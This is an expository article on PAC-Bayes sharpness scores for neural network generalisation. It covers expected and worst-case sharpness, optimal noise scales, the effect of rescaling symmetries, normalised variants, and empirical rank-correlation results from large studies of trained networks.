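The link between noise tolerance and simplicity is older than PAC-Bayes. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed adding Gaussian noise to the weights during training and balancing the extra error against the information that the noise removes from the weights. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber expressed the idea geometrically, in terms of flat minima. Each weight of a network in a flat minimum can be written with only a few digits, and under the minimum description length principle, models with shorter descriptions generalise better. The PAC-Bayes divergence is also smaller when the weights need fewer digits. In the earlier example with uniform distributions, making a weight's interval ten times narrower increased the divergence by ln 10 (about 2.3), the information in one more decimal digit.

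Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, introduced a sharpness measure that is practical for large networks. They wanted to know why networks trained on large batches of examples generalise worse than networks trained on small ones. Their measure lets each weight w_i change by at most ε(|w_i| + 1), with ε = 0.001 or 0.0005, and searches this box for the highest training loss:

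sharpness = 100 · (highest loss in the box − loss at w) / (1 + loss at w).

For a fully connected network on MNIST, the sharpness at ε = 0.001 was 1.2 after training with batches of 256 examples and 205 after training with batches of a tenth of the data. The loss at w was close to zero, so a value of 205 means the loss could rise by about 2, compared with a loss of ln 10 = 2.3 for a network that gives all ten digits equal probability.

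This is a worst-case sharpness, and a few directions can determine it. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply in only about 5% of directions and was fairly flat in most others. The PAC-Bayes bound instead contains the expected sharpness, which averages over random noise in all directions.

### The best noise scale

More noise raises the expected sharpness but lowers the complexity term, so a natural score is the smallest sum of the two.

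For small noise, the expected sharpness has a simple formula. The derivation replaces the training error, which has no useful second derivatives, with a smooth loss between 0 and 1, for which the theorem also holds. Let the noise add u_i to weight i. Up to second order, the loss changes by

(sum over i of g_i·u_i) + ½ · (sum over i and j of H_ij·u_i·u_j),

where g_i are the first derivatives of the loss and H_ij the second. The first sum averages to zero because the noise does. In the second, the products of two different weights' noise also average to zero, and each u_i² averages σ². Hence

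expected sharpness ≈ (σ²/2) · T,

where T is the Hessian trace, the sum of the second derivatives H_ii, one for each weight.

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked this formula on pretrained networks fine-tuned for new tasks. They averaged the rise in loss over 100 random draws of the noise, and the formula was accurate to within 3% at the noise scales they tested. They also point out that averaging the losses at w + u and w − u cancels the first sum in every draw, which makes the curvature easier to estimate.

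With equal noise scales for prior and posterior, the divergence is D²/(2σ²). Leaving out the small logarithmic term, the complexity term is then D/(2σ√m), and the quantity to minimise is

σ²T/2 + D/(2σ√m).

Its derivative with respect to σ is zero when σT = D/(2σ²√m), which gives

σ³ = D / (2T√m).

At this noise scale the complexity term equals σ²T, exactly twice the expected sharpness. The sum is 1.5·σ²T, or

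1.5 · ( T·D² / (4m) )^(1/3).

If T = 100, D = 10 and m = 50,000, the best noise scale is about 0.061, and the test loss can exceed the training loss by at most about 0.55.

| Noise scale σ | Expected sharpness | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 0.061 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

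The score depends on the curvature T and the distance D only through the product T·D². If one network has moved twice as far from its initial weights as another, the two get the same score when the first has a quarter of the curvature.

The cube root comes from the square-root form of the theorem. Olivier Catoni introduced a linear form, which multiplies the training loss by a factor slightly above 1 and adds a constant c times the divergence divided by m. Minimising σ²T/2 + c·D²/(2σ²m) over σ then gives √(c·T·D²/m). The bound of Zhang, Li and Ju has this shape. Eight times as much data halves the cube-root version and reduces the linear version by a factor of 2.8. Both versions rank networks trained on the same number of examples in the same order, because both increase with T·D².

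However, T in their bound is an upper limit on the Hessian trace over all the weight settings under consideration and all possible data, not the trace of one trained network on its training set. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, use a finer quantity for each layer, the curvature in the direction fine-tuning moved the weights, multiplied by the squared distance. This can be much smaller than T·D², because the trace sums the curvature in every direction. But their bound takes the largest value over all possible examples, which they suggest approximating with the training, validation and test examples together. A number computed partly from the test examples cannot limit the test error in advance, though it may still help explain why one network generalises better than another.

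The same trade-off can set a separate noise scale for each weight. Wang, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Generalization Properties in Neural Networks*, start from a linear form in which the divergence is divided by a constant η. Apart from a correction for changing curvature, the best variance for weight i is

1 / ( η·H_ii + 1/σ_P² ).

A weight with no curvature keeps the prior's variance, and a strongly curved one gets a variance of about 1/(ηH_ii). Apart from safeguards for very small values, Wang and colleagues' score sums ln(|w_i|·√H_ii) over the weights, so it is high when large weights have high curvature. Their bound also contains the number of weights divided by the number of examples, which makes it vacuous for most modern networks. They leave this term out of the score because it is the same for all networks of one size, so the derivation does not support comparing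 networks of different sizes. To compute the score, they replaced the second derivatives with squared gradients, and they describe their experiments as heuristic.

### Measuring the noise scale directly

The Hessian trace describes the loss only very close to the trained weights. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues measured noise tolerance directly while comparing more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They looked for the largest noise scale σ at which the noisy network's average training error is at most 10%.

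Their search is a bisection over a range of noise scales. At each step, it draws several noisy copies of the network at the midpoint scale and averages their accuracy on random batches of training examples. If the copies make too many mistakes, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the range, and otherwise it becomes the new lower end. The search stops when the error is close enough to the target or the range is very narrow. This works only if the error rises steadily with the noise, which Jiang and colleagues report for almost all their networks.

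The paper's definition sets the noisy network's training error at 10%, while its algorithm looks for a change of 10 percentage points from the trained network's accuracy. The difference is small here because nearly all the networks made mistakes on fewer than 1% of their training examples. It would matter for networks that fit their data less well, and the definition would not work for a network whose training error is already above 10%.

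Using the same target for every network makes the scores comparable, because the square-root bound is then 10% plus the complexity term for all of them. If the networks also have the same number of training examples, their bounds differ only through D²/σ², apart from logarithmic terms, and a lower score means a smaller bound.

This recipe agrees with the earlier derivation as long as the quadratic formula holds at the target. Setting σ²T/2 = 0.1 gives σ² = 0.2/T, so D²/σ² = 5·T·D². With T = 100 and D = 10, the noise scale is 0.045 and the sum of the two terms is 0.60, compared with 0.55 at the best σ. The fixed target raises the sum only slightly in this case, and the ranking is the same.

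Jiang and colleagues computed the score with two reference points, the initial weights and zero. When the reference point is zero, the length of w replaces D. They also used 1/σ² alone to see how much the noise scale contributes without the distance.

### Worst-case and magnitude-aware versions

The PAC-Bayes theorem can also produce a score from worst-case sharpness. Gaussian noise rarely moves any weight very far. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the noise in every one of d weights is at most

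α = σ · √( 2·ln(2d/δ) ),

which is about 6.2σ for a million weights and δ = 0.01. Jiang and colleagues replace the average error of the noisy network with the highest training error that any change of at most α per weight can cause. In terms of α, the divergence D²/(2σ²) becomes D²·ln(2d/δ)/α². Its score uses the largest α at which the worst training error in the box is still at most 10%.

Finding the worst point is harder than averaging over noise. The search runs gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss and pulls the weights back whenever they leave the allowed region. It starts with a little random noise because the gradient at a well-trained network is almost zero. If the ascent misses the worst point, the network appears to tolerate larger changes than it does, and its score is too low. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the training method of Foret and colleagues, also uses a worst case,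 but within a fixed distance of the weights rather than within a box.

Expected and worst-case sharpness can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose network A has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in the others, while network B has a curvature of 1 in each of 10,000 directions. The Hessian trace is 100 for A and 10,000 for B, so B is a hundred times sharper under random noise. But the largest curvature is 100 in A and 1 in B, so A is a hundred times sharper under the worst-case weight change of a fixed length.

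Noise with σ = 0.05 flips the sign of a weight of 0.01 in about 42% of draws but hardly affects a weight of 1. Jiang and colleagues therefore use magnitude-aware noise, with a variance of σ′²·w_i² + ε² for weight i. Setting ε = 0.001 keeps the noise from vanishing for weights near zero. With σ′ = 0.5, the noise is typically half the size of the weight and flips its sign in about 2% of draws. The worst-case version allows each weight to change by at most α′·|w_i| + ε.

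The table lists the main part of each score. Every version uses the largest noise or change that keeps the training error at 10%.

| Disturbance of weight i | Score with distance | Score without distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of scale σ | D²/(4σ²) | 1/σ² |
| Any change up to α | D²·ln(2d)/(4α²) | 1/α² |
| Gaussian noise of scale about σ′·\|w_i\| | ¼ · sum over weights of a logarithm | 1/σ′² |
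| Any change up to about α′·\|w_i\| | ¼ · sum over weights of a logarithm | 1/α′² |

The logarithms arise because the prior may not depend on the trained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest setting the noise scale σ_i for each weight to a multiple of the weight's size plus a constant, and write the divergence as the sum of w_i²/(2σ_i²). This formula requires the prior to have the same σ_i as the posterior, which makes the prior depend on the trained weights. If the constant is zero, each weight adds the same amount whatever its value, and the divergence depends only on the number of weights and the relative noise scale.

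Jiang and colleagues avoid this by giving the prior one common variance for all weights and choosing the best value. Each weight then adds ½·ln(σ_P²/s_i) to the divergence, where s_i is the variance of its noise. The divergence is large because small weights get small noise. With a prior centred at zero, trained weights that follow a Gaussian distribution, and σ′ = 0.5, it is about 1.4 per weight, or 1.4 million for a million weights, which makes the bound vacuous with 50,000 examples.

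The published formula for the divergence also does not match the noise when the reference point is w₀. The noise variance depends on the weight w_i, but the formula uses the change w_i − w₀_i. For a weight of 0.04 that has moved by 0.01, with σ′ = 0.5, the formula's variance is about one-fifteenth of the variance of the added noise. The scores 1/σ′² and 1/α′² avoid this problem because they do not use the divergence, and 1/α′² was the best of these scores at ranking the networks in the study.

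### From a bound to a score

Dropping the constants has little effect. For Gaussian noise, the full score used by Jiang and colleagues is D²/(4σ²) + ln(m/δ) + 10. The 10 accounts for searching among fewer than 20,000 noise scales, since ln 20,000 is about 9.9. With D = 10, σ = 0.05, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the first term is 10,000 and the other two total about 25. In the worst-case version, the score divides by 4α² instead of the bound's 2α² and drops δ from the logarithm. This roughly halves the score but barely changes how it ranks the networks. The scores also leave out the allowance for estimating the noisy error from a limited number of draws, which Dziugaite and Roy included in their bound.

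Dropping the distance is more serious, because the theorem then no longer applies. Suppose network A moved a distance D = 10 and tolerates noise of σ = 0.05, while network B moved D = 20 and tolerates σ = 0.08. The score D²/σ² is 40,000 for A and 62,500 for B, so the bound is lower for A. The score 1/σ² is 400 for A and 156 for B, which favours B. No bound can depend on 1/σ² alone, because rescaling the weights can change σ without changing any prediction.

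Even the complete bound does not prove that the network with the lower score generalises better, because it only gives an upper limit for each network. One network may have a limit of 55% and another a limit of 60% when both have a test error of 8%, or when the second has the lower error. Only experiments can show whether the score ranks networks correctly.

The 10% target does not come from the theorem either. The best σ generally differs between networks, and so does the training error at that σ. In the worked example, the expected sharpness at the best noise scale was 0.18, nearly twice the target. Changing the target can also change the ranking of two networks when the loss around them has different shapes.

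### Why small and large noise can disagree

The Hessian trace predicts the effect of noise only while the curvature stays roughly constant. Wang and colleagues limit the error of this approximation with a number ρ, the most that the curvature can change per unit of distance. The expected sharpness is then at most

σ²T/2 + (ρ/6) · (average of the cubed length of the noise vector).

With a million weights and σ = 0.05, the noise vector has length about 50, which cubed is 125,000. For T = 100, the first term is 0.125, and the second is smaller only if ρ is below 0.000006. This limit on ρ is pessimistic, because for a smooth loss the third-order changes cancel on average and the first correction grows like σ⁴. But it shows that local curvature guarantees little in a large network.

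A loss that depends on a single weight illustrates the disagreement. When noise moves the weight by u, let the loss of network A rise by

0.15 · (1 − e^(−u²/0.0002)),

which is a narrow dip that soon levels off at 0.15. Let the loss of network B rise by 250u², a wider bowl that keeps getting steeper. The second derivative at the minimum is 1,500 for A and 500 for B.

| Noise scale σ | Average rise in loss, A | Average rise in loss, B |
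|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 0.0173 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.03 | 0.103 | 0.225 |

If the target is an average rise of 0.05, A tolerates a noise scale σ of 0.011 and B tolerates 0.014, so 1/σ² is higher for A. If the target is 0.1, A tolerates 0.028 and B only 0.020, so the order reverses. The curvature at the minimum is higher for A, which matches only the first ranking.

Keskar and colleagues' measurements of worst-case sharpness show a similar reversal. They trained a shallow and a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with large batches. At ε = 0.001, the deep network was sharper (925 against 707). When they halved the box, the shallow network was sharper (227 against 175). If the loss were quadratic, halving the box would divide the sharpness by four. Across their six large-batch networks, it divided the sharpness by between 2.5 and 5.3. The search for the worst point was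 approximate, so it may account for some of this variation.

Instead of using a single σ, Neyshabur and colleagues prefer to plot a curve of expected sharpness against divergence for each network, where each noise scale gives one point. The ranking of two networks depends on the target only if their curves cross.

Scores based on the loss can also disagree with scores based on the error. Suppose a two-class ReLU network with a logistic loss outputs 2 for the correct class on some example, and someone multiplies its last layer by 3. The output becomes 6, and every prediction stays the same. Noise in the earlier layers causes the same mistakes as before, so the noise scale at which those layers reach 10% error does not change. But the loss is flatter at larger outputs, and its second derivatives with respect to the earlier layers' weights on this example fall by a factor of about 4.7. The Hessian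 trace for these layers would therefore fall while their noise scale stays the same.

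## Can two networks that compute the same function get different scores?

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still get very different PAC-Bayes sharpness scores. The smallest example is the two-weight network f(x) = v·relu(u·x) with u = v = 1. Its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, which it fits exactly, and the loss is half the squared error. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because the output is u·v·x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and u·v is still 1.

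At zero error, the second derivative of this loss with respect to a weight is the square of the output's derivative with respect to that weight. The output's derivative is v with respect to u and u with respect to v, so the Hessian trace T is u² + v².

| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace T | 2 | 100.01 |
| Product of the two | 4 | 10,002 |

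With zero as the reference point, T·D² rises by a factor of about 2,500. The smallest sum of expected sharpness and the complexity term is proportional to the cube root of T·D², so it rises by a factor of 13.6. Using the initial weights as the reference point makes the increase larger here. If u and v both started at 0.5, T·D² would rise from 1 to about 9,000.

### What the rescaling argument refutes

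Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this rescaling symmetry to argue against several definitions of flatness. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the first layer's second derivatives by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². Every minimum with some curvature therefore has an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature and Hessian trace are arbitrarily large. Measures that tolerate a few steep directions have the same problem, because rescaling a deep network can make all the non-zero curvatures large at once, except for at most as many as the smallest layer has weights.

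Worst-case sharpness fails in a similar way. If u = 0.001 and v = 1,000 in the toy network, a search that may change each weight by slightly more than 0.001 can set u to zero, which makes the output zero for every input. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region has a different problem, because it makes all minima equally flat. In the toy network, the region where u·v lies between 0.9 and 1.1 is a strip that narrows as u grows but has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues found no such counterexample for a version of worst-case sharpness that searches only a random subspace of the weights.

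The argument also extends beyond ReLU networks. If a program stores t and computes a weight as w = 100t, the curvature of the loss with respect to t is 10,000 times its curvature with respect to w. Flatness is therefore meaningful only for a fixed parameterisation of the network.

A network need not be flat to generalise, because whenever one network generalises better than another, there is a copy of the better one that generalises equally well and is sharper than both. Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima found by ordinary training have tended to be flatter when they generalise well. Their argument shows that these sharp copies exist, but training may rarely reach them.

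Flatness is not sufficient for generalisation either, but showing this takes a separate argument. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, proved that flatness implies generalisation for two-layer ReLU networks in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly. Which case holds depends on the data and the architecture.

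The PAC-Bayes bounds for the two toy networks are both valid, but one is looser. Dinh and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that rewriting the weights in other coordinates changes flatness but not the KL divergence. In the toy example, if we give u and v noise of scale σ and centre a prior of the same width at zero, the divergence is 1/σ². If we rescale the prior along with the posterior, u has noise of scale 10σ and v has noise of scale σ/10 under both, and the divergence is still 1/σ². The score changes only because the usual prior has one width for all weights and is not rescaled with the network.

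### Why distance and sharpness belong together

If the loss is the same at w and at c·w for every positive c, scaling all the weights by c does not change the ratio of their length to the noise scale the network tolerates. Adding noise c·ε to c·w has the same effect on the loss as adding ε to w, so the tolerated noise scale is multiplied by c, as is the length of the weights. The product of the squared length and the Hessian trace is also unchanged, because the squared length is multiplied by c² and the trace is divided by c².

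Either quantity alone is easy to manipulate. With c = 10, the trace falls a hundredfold and the network looks much flatter, though its predictions are identical. With c = 0.1, the squared length of the weights falls a hundredfold. Only the combination of the two stays the same, which is another reason, besides the theorem requiring it, to keep the distance in the score.

The condition holds for the training error of a ReLU network without bias terms, because scaling the weights multiplies all the outputs by the same factor and doesn't change the predicted class. It also holds for the loss when normalisation layers remove the effect of the weights' scale. The scale cancels exactly in the bound only if the reference point w₀ is zero, because scaling w while w₀ stays fixed does not scale the distance between them by the same factor.

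### Three repairs

Batch normalisation standardises each hidden unit's input, using a mean μ and a standard deviation s, then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another, β. The weights w that feed the unit can therefore have any scale. If they grow tenfold, so does s, and the output is the same. Jiang and colleagues remove this freedom by folding the normalisation into the layer before it. Since

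γ·(w·x − μ)/s + β = (γ/s)·w·x + (β − γμ/s),

the fused weights are γw/s, which do not depend on the scale of w. What remains is an ordinary ReLU network, and it still has the freedom of the toy example. Multiplying γ and β in one layer by 10 makes its fused weights ten times larger and the next layer's ten times smaller.

A second repair chooses the noise scale separately for each layer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, give every weight matrix its own prior width and pick it after training from a list fixed in advance. They use the linear form of the bound, which divides the divergence by a constant λ. Write W for the length of one layer's weights and H for that layer's share of the Hessian trace. The layer's contribution is

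σ²H/2 + W²/(2λσ²),

and the best σ reduces it to W·√H/√λ. Their score, matrix-normalised sharpness, is the sum of W·√H over the layers. In the toy example it is 1 + 1 = 2 before and after the rescaling.

Matrix-normalised sharpness is the square root of the smallest T·D², with D measured from zero, that any layer-by-layer rescaling can achieve. Multiplying a layer by a factor a changes W² to a²W² and H to H/a². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total squared length times the total trace is at least the square of the sum of W·√H, and some choice of factors makes the two equal. Balancing the layers first and then computing T·D² would therefore rank networks in the same order.

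A single hidden unit can also be rescaled by dividing its incoming weights and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same factor. In an example from Tsuzuku and colleagues with two small matrices, dividing the first row of one by 10 and multiplying the first column of the other by 10 raises the second matrix's length from 13.2 to 86.6 without changing the function. Their final score, normalised sharpness, therefore assigns a number to each row and column, and sets each weight's noise scale to the product of its row and column numbers. No formula gives the best values for these numbers, but the problem is convex in their logarithms, so gradient descent can find them.

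To test the score, they trained 100 networks of each of several kinds, replacing a random share of the labels with noise. For Wide ResNets (a type of convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, the correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.71 for the plain Hessian trace and 0.91 for normalised sharpness. The improvement may not be due to normalisation alone, because the normalised score also uses a loss that standardises the network's outputs, so that scaling up the last layer cannot make the loss look flatter.

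The third repair is magnitude-aware noise. If the noise multiplies each weight by a random factor, the toy network's output depends only on u·v and the two factors, so noise of any size affects both versions identically. The matching curvature, the sum of w_i²·H_ii over the weights, is 2 for both. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this curvature in the form of a Hessian with each row and column multiplied by the magnitude of its weight.

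The small constants that researchers add to such noise break the invariance. Jiang and colleagues' noise has a minimum scale of 0.001. For u = 10,000 and v = 0.0001, noise of that size on v alone changes the output by about 10, when the correct output is 1. Keskar and colleagues' box, proportional to |w_i| + 1, hardly depends on the weights when they are small. It is only 4% wider for a weight of 0.04 than for a weight of zero. Neyshabur and colleagues used noise proportional to 10|w_i| + 1, which is 40% larger for a weight of 0.04 than for a weight of zero.

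### What invariance costs

Each prior width picked from a list after training adds the natural logarithm of the list's length to the divergence. Tsuzuku and colleagues' list contains every positive number that a computer's floating-point format can represent, so with 32-bit numbers each choice adds about 21.5. The table applies this to a network with three weight matrices of 1,000 × 1,000.

| Prior widths | Number of widths | Added divergence | Harmless rescalings |
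|---|---|---|---|
| One for the network | 1 | 21 | all weights together |
| One per matrix | 3 | 64 | whole layers |
| One per row and column | 6,000 | 129,000 | single hidden units |
| One per weight | 3,000,000 | 64 million | every weight separately |

With 50,000 examples, a penalty of 64 is negligible and one of 64 million makes the bound useless. The row-and-column version falls in between, but its penalty of 129,000 alone gives an error limit of 92% in the kl form. A list of 100 candidate noise widths would cut the penalty to about 28,000 and the limit to 42%, but the widths would fit less exactly. Normalised sharpness leaves the penalty out, which is harmless when comparing networks of one architecture but not when comparing networks of different widths.

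A prior with no preferred scale can make the divergence independent of the size of the weights. Suppose the prior is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over all magnitudes from 0.000001 to 1 and over both signs, and the posterior keeps the sign of a weight and varies its magnitude by 10% either way. The divergence is then ln(27.6/0.2) = 4.9 for a weight of 0.5 and also for a weight of 0.0005. But each of a million weights now adds 4.9, so the divergence is little more than a count of the weights, as it is with magnitude-aware noise.

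The effect appears in Jiang and colleagues' results. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when a score orders networks exactly as their generalisation gaps do and −1 when it reverses the order. The complete magnitude-aware score for worst-case sharpness had a correlation of −0.909 among networks that differed only in depth and −0.171 among those that differed only in width. The number of weights had the same two correlations. Their tables conflict on the Gaussian version, with a depth correlation near +0.9 in one and −0.9 in another.

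The score 1/σ′² avoids the count because it leaves out the divergence. This loses less information than dropping the distance from an ordinary score. If all d weights have similar sizes, noise of relative scale σ′ has an absolute scale of σ = σ′·|w|/√d, where |w| is the length of the weight vector. The score then equals |w|²/(dσ²), which already includes |w|.

### The same predictor from two learning rates

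*Position*, by Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis, gives a case in which training itself scales the weights. This addresses a possible objection to the toy example, that nobody trains a network and then multiplies a layer by 10. The paper extends a 2019 result by Li and Arora on networks that compute the same function when all their weights grow by a common factor.

In such a network, multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c. To turn the weight vector by the same angle, a step must be c times longer, so the learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient) must be c² times larger. Zhang and Louis prove that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to a run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes on a matching schedule. After t steps, the second run's weights are α^(−t) times the first's, for a constant α just below 1,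 but the two networks make the same predictions at every step.

The growth can be large under ordinary settings. With a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9 (momentum carries part of each step over into the next), the theorem allows α = 0.9995. After 10,000 steps, the twin's weights are about 150 times longer and its learning rate is about 22,000 times higher.

Zhang and Louis tried this on MNIST with a fully connected network that had normalisation after each hidden layer and a frozen output layer. As they increased the growth rate, the test error stayed near 10%, while the PAC-Bayes scores rose by many orders of magnitude, with and without weight decay.

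That rise is probably so large because the output layer is frozen. If all the weights grew together, the tolerated noise should grow with them, and the ratio of weight length to noise scale should stay the same. But the output layer does not grow, and a single noise scale for the whole network cannot exceed what that layer tolerates. If that limit is 0.1 and the other weights grow from a length of 10 to 10,000, the squared ratio rises from 10,000 to 10 billion. If this explanation is right, the experiment resembles the toy example, since one part of the network grows relative to another, and a separate noise scale for each layer would remove most of the rise.

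### Scores on functions instead of weights

Cheng and colleagues point out that rescaling is only one way to write the same function differently. Suppose the toy network gains two hidden units, each with an incoming weight of 1, and their outgoing weights are 10 and −10. Their contributions cancel for every input, but independent noise in their weights does not, so the sum of w_i²·H_ii rises from 2 to 402. Matrix-normalised sharpness rises from 2 to 49. Reordering the hidden units, the symmetry behind the preference for w₀ as a reference point, also leaves the function unchanged.

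A score computed from the outputs alone is the same for any two networks that compute the same function. To compute their function norm, Cheng and colleagues run the network on a fixed reference set and subtract the average class output for each input, because adding the same number to every class does not change the predicted probabilities. The norm is the Euclidean length of the vector of all the resulting values. Computing it takes one pass over the reference set, and they interpret it as a stand-in for a divergence between distributions over functions. If the prior and posterior were both Gaussian over these outputs with the same variance s², and the prior were centred at zero, the divergence would be the squared norm divided by 2s².

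The function norm also has weaknesses. It depends on the choice of reference set, and tripling the last layer's parameters triples the norm without changing any predicted class. It also doesn't measure tolerance to noise in the weights, because it depends only on the function the network computes. Cheng and colleagues pair it with a sharpness measure based on the weights, which would still be affected by the two cancelling units.

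A full PAC-Bayes bound can be stated over functions instead of weights. Grouping together all the weight settings that compute the same function can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) gives a reason to expect much smaller values. In terms of weights, its posterior covers the entire region with zero training error, whereas a Gaussian covers a small cloud around one point in that region. The KL divergence is then ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a network drawn from the prior fits the training data.

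The probability p is hard to compute. If ln(1/p) were 5,000, close to Dziugaite and Roy's smallest divergence on MNIST, only one random network in e^5000 would fit the data, which is too rare to estimate p by sampling. Researchers instead approximate a very wide random network by a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. This requires a covariance for every pair of training inputs. For 50,000 examples, the 2.5 billion covariances fill 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. For the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, they would fill about 13 terabytes. The time for the standard calculations grows with the cube of the number of examples.

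The approximation also gives the same number to every network of one architecture that fits the same data, however it was trained, so it cannot rank such networks. Zhang and Louis regard estimating complexity in function space for large trained networks as a major open challenge.

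## Does the score rank networks by how well they generalise?

Rescaling a network can make its sharpness score misleading, but this doesn't show how often the score is misleading for ordinarily trained networks. To find out, researchers train many networks, compute each one's score, and check whether networks with lower scores have smaller generalisation gaps. The result depends on which networks they compare and how they count ranking errors.

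### Random labels, confusion sets and extra width

Neyshabur and colleagues first compared networks whose correct ranking is known. They trained a VGG network, a type of convolutional network, to zero training error on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. A good measure should be higher for random labels. It should also grow faster for them as the number of examples rises, because the network has to memorise each random label separately.

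Keskar and colleagues' worst-case sharpness, with ε = 0.0005, failed this test because, in the smaller experiments, it was lower for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true labels.

They then plotted expected sharpness against divergence for each network, using noise that depended on the size of each weight. For a single noise scale σ, the quadratic approximation gives an expected sharpness of σ²T/2, and the divergence is D²/(2σ²). Their product is T·D²/4 at every noise scale, so each network traces a hyperbola, and the network with the lower T·D² has the lower curve throughout. Two curves can cross only where the approximation breaks down.

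In the experiment, the curves for true labels were well below those for random labels. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels had larger norms. Adding training examples also moved the random-label curves much more than the true-label curves. Sharpness and norm together ranked the networks correctly, whereas worst-case sharpness alone did not. But the test is fairly easy, because four measures that use only weight norms and margins also passed it.

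In a second experiment, each network trained on the same 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a varying number of randomly labelled images, called the "confusion set". All the networks fitted the 10,000 true labels perfectly, but their test error rose with the size of the confusion set. Sharpness alone again ranked the networks poorly. At any fixed expected sharpness, however, the networks with higher test error had larger norms.

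Both experiments produce networks that generalise badly by training on wrong labels. Neyshabur and colleagues also varied the number of hidden units in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, which is something practitioners do change. A network with 32 units already fitted the training data, and the test error kept falling as they added more. The curves of sharpness against divergence also fell, but only up to 128 units. Beyond that, the curves no longer followed the test error, and a measure based on the layers' norms and the margin began to rise. They concluded that none of the measures they examined was enough to explain generalisation.

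### Counting right and wrong orderings

Jiang and colleagues regard random labels as an artificial way to create differences between networks. They also distrust experiments that vary only one or two training settings, because a setting can affect both the score and the gap without any direct link between the two. They therefore varied seven settings and gave each of them three values:

- batch size (32, 64 or 128 examples)
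- dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training (none, 25% or 50%)
- depth (2, 4 or 8 blocks of convolutional layers)
- width (192, 384 or 768 channels)
- learning rate
- weight decay
- optimiser (stochastic gradient descent with momentum, Adam or RMSProp).

The 3⁷ combinations give 2,187 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, reached 0.01. If every network had trained for a fixed number of steps instead, some would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues left out the networks that missed the target, which were fewer than 5% of the total.

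Kendall's rank correlation measures how well the ordering of networks by score matches their ordering by generalisation gap. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the network with the higher score also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. The correlation is the average over all pairs, so a value of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the right order.

A single influential setting can dominate this average. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that identifies a network's depth but ranks networks of equal depth at random, which would have a correlation of 0.362 over all their networks. To avoid this, they also compute the correlation within groups of three networks that differ in only one setting, with 729 groups per setting. They average over the groups for each setting, then over the seven settings. The depth-only measure has an averaged rank correlation of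 only 0.11.

The table shows the results for two PAC-Bayes scores measured from zero, for the magnitude-aware worst-case score 1/α′², and for the squared distance from initialisation.

| Setting varied | Gaussian noise, from zero | Worst case, from zero | 1/α′² | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.526 | 0.542 | 0.570 | −0.317 |
| Dropout | −0.076 | −0.359 | 0.148 | −0.833 |
| Learning rate | 0.705 | 0.716 | 0.762 | −0.718 |
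| Depth | 0.546 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.526 |
| Optimiser | 0.341 | 0.297 | 0.297 | −0.214 |
| Weight decay | 0.564 | 0.591 | 0.741 | −0.669 |
| Width | −0.086 | 0.185 | 0.269 | −0.166 |
| Average | 0.360 | 0.398 | 0.516 | −0.341 |

An average of 0.360 means that the score orders about 68% of these pairs correctly, and 0.516 means about 76%. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps after adding random errors. Errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points gave an average of 0.487, and 5 points gave 0.256. The best score therefore ranks the networks slightly better than a measurement of the gap that is typically off by 2 points.

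The PAC-Bayes score fails to rank networks correctly when dropout varies. More dropout reduced the generalisation gap in nearly every group (ranking the networks by dropout rate alone gives a correlation of 0.969), but it also tended to increase the norm of the weights, which raises the score. There was little for the score to predict when width varied, because wider networks had smaller gaps only slightly more often than not (a correlation of 0.171).

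The worst-case score ranked networks better than the Gaussian one, although its bound is always looser. The same was true with magnitude-aware noise, where the Gaussian score (1/σ′²) averaged 0.315 and the worst-case score (1/α′²) averaged 0.516. A tighter bound does not necessarily give a better ranking.

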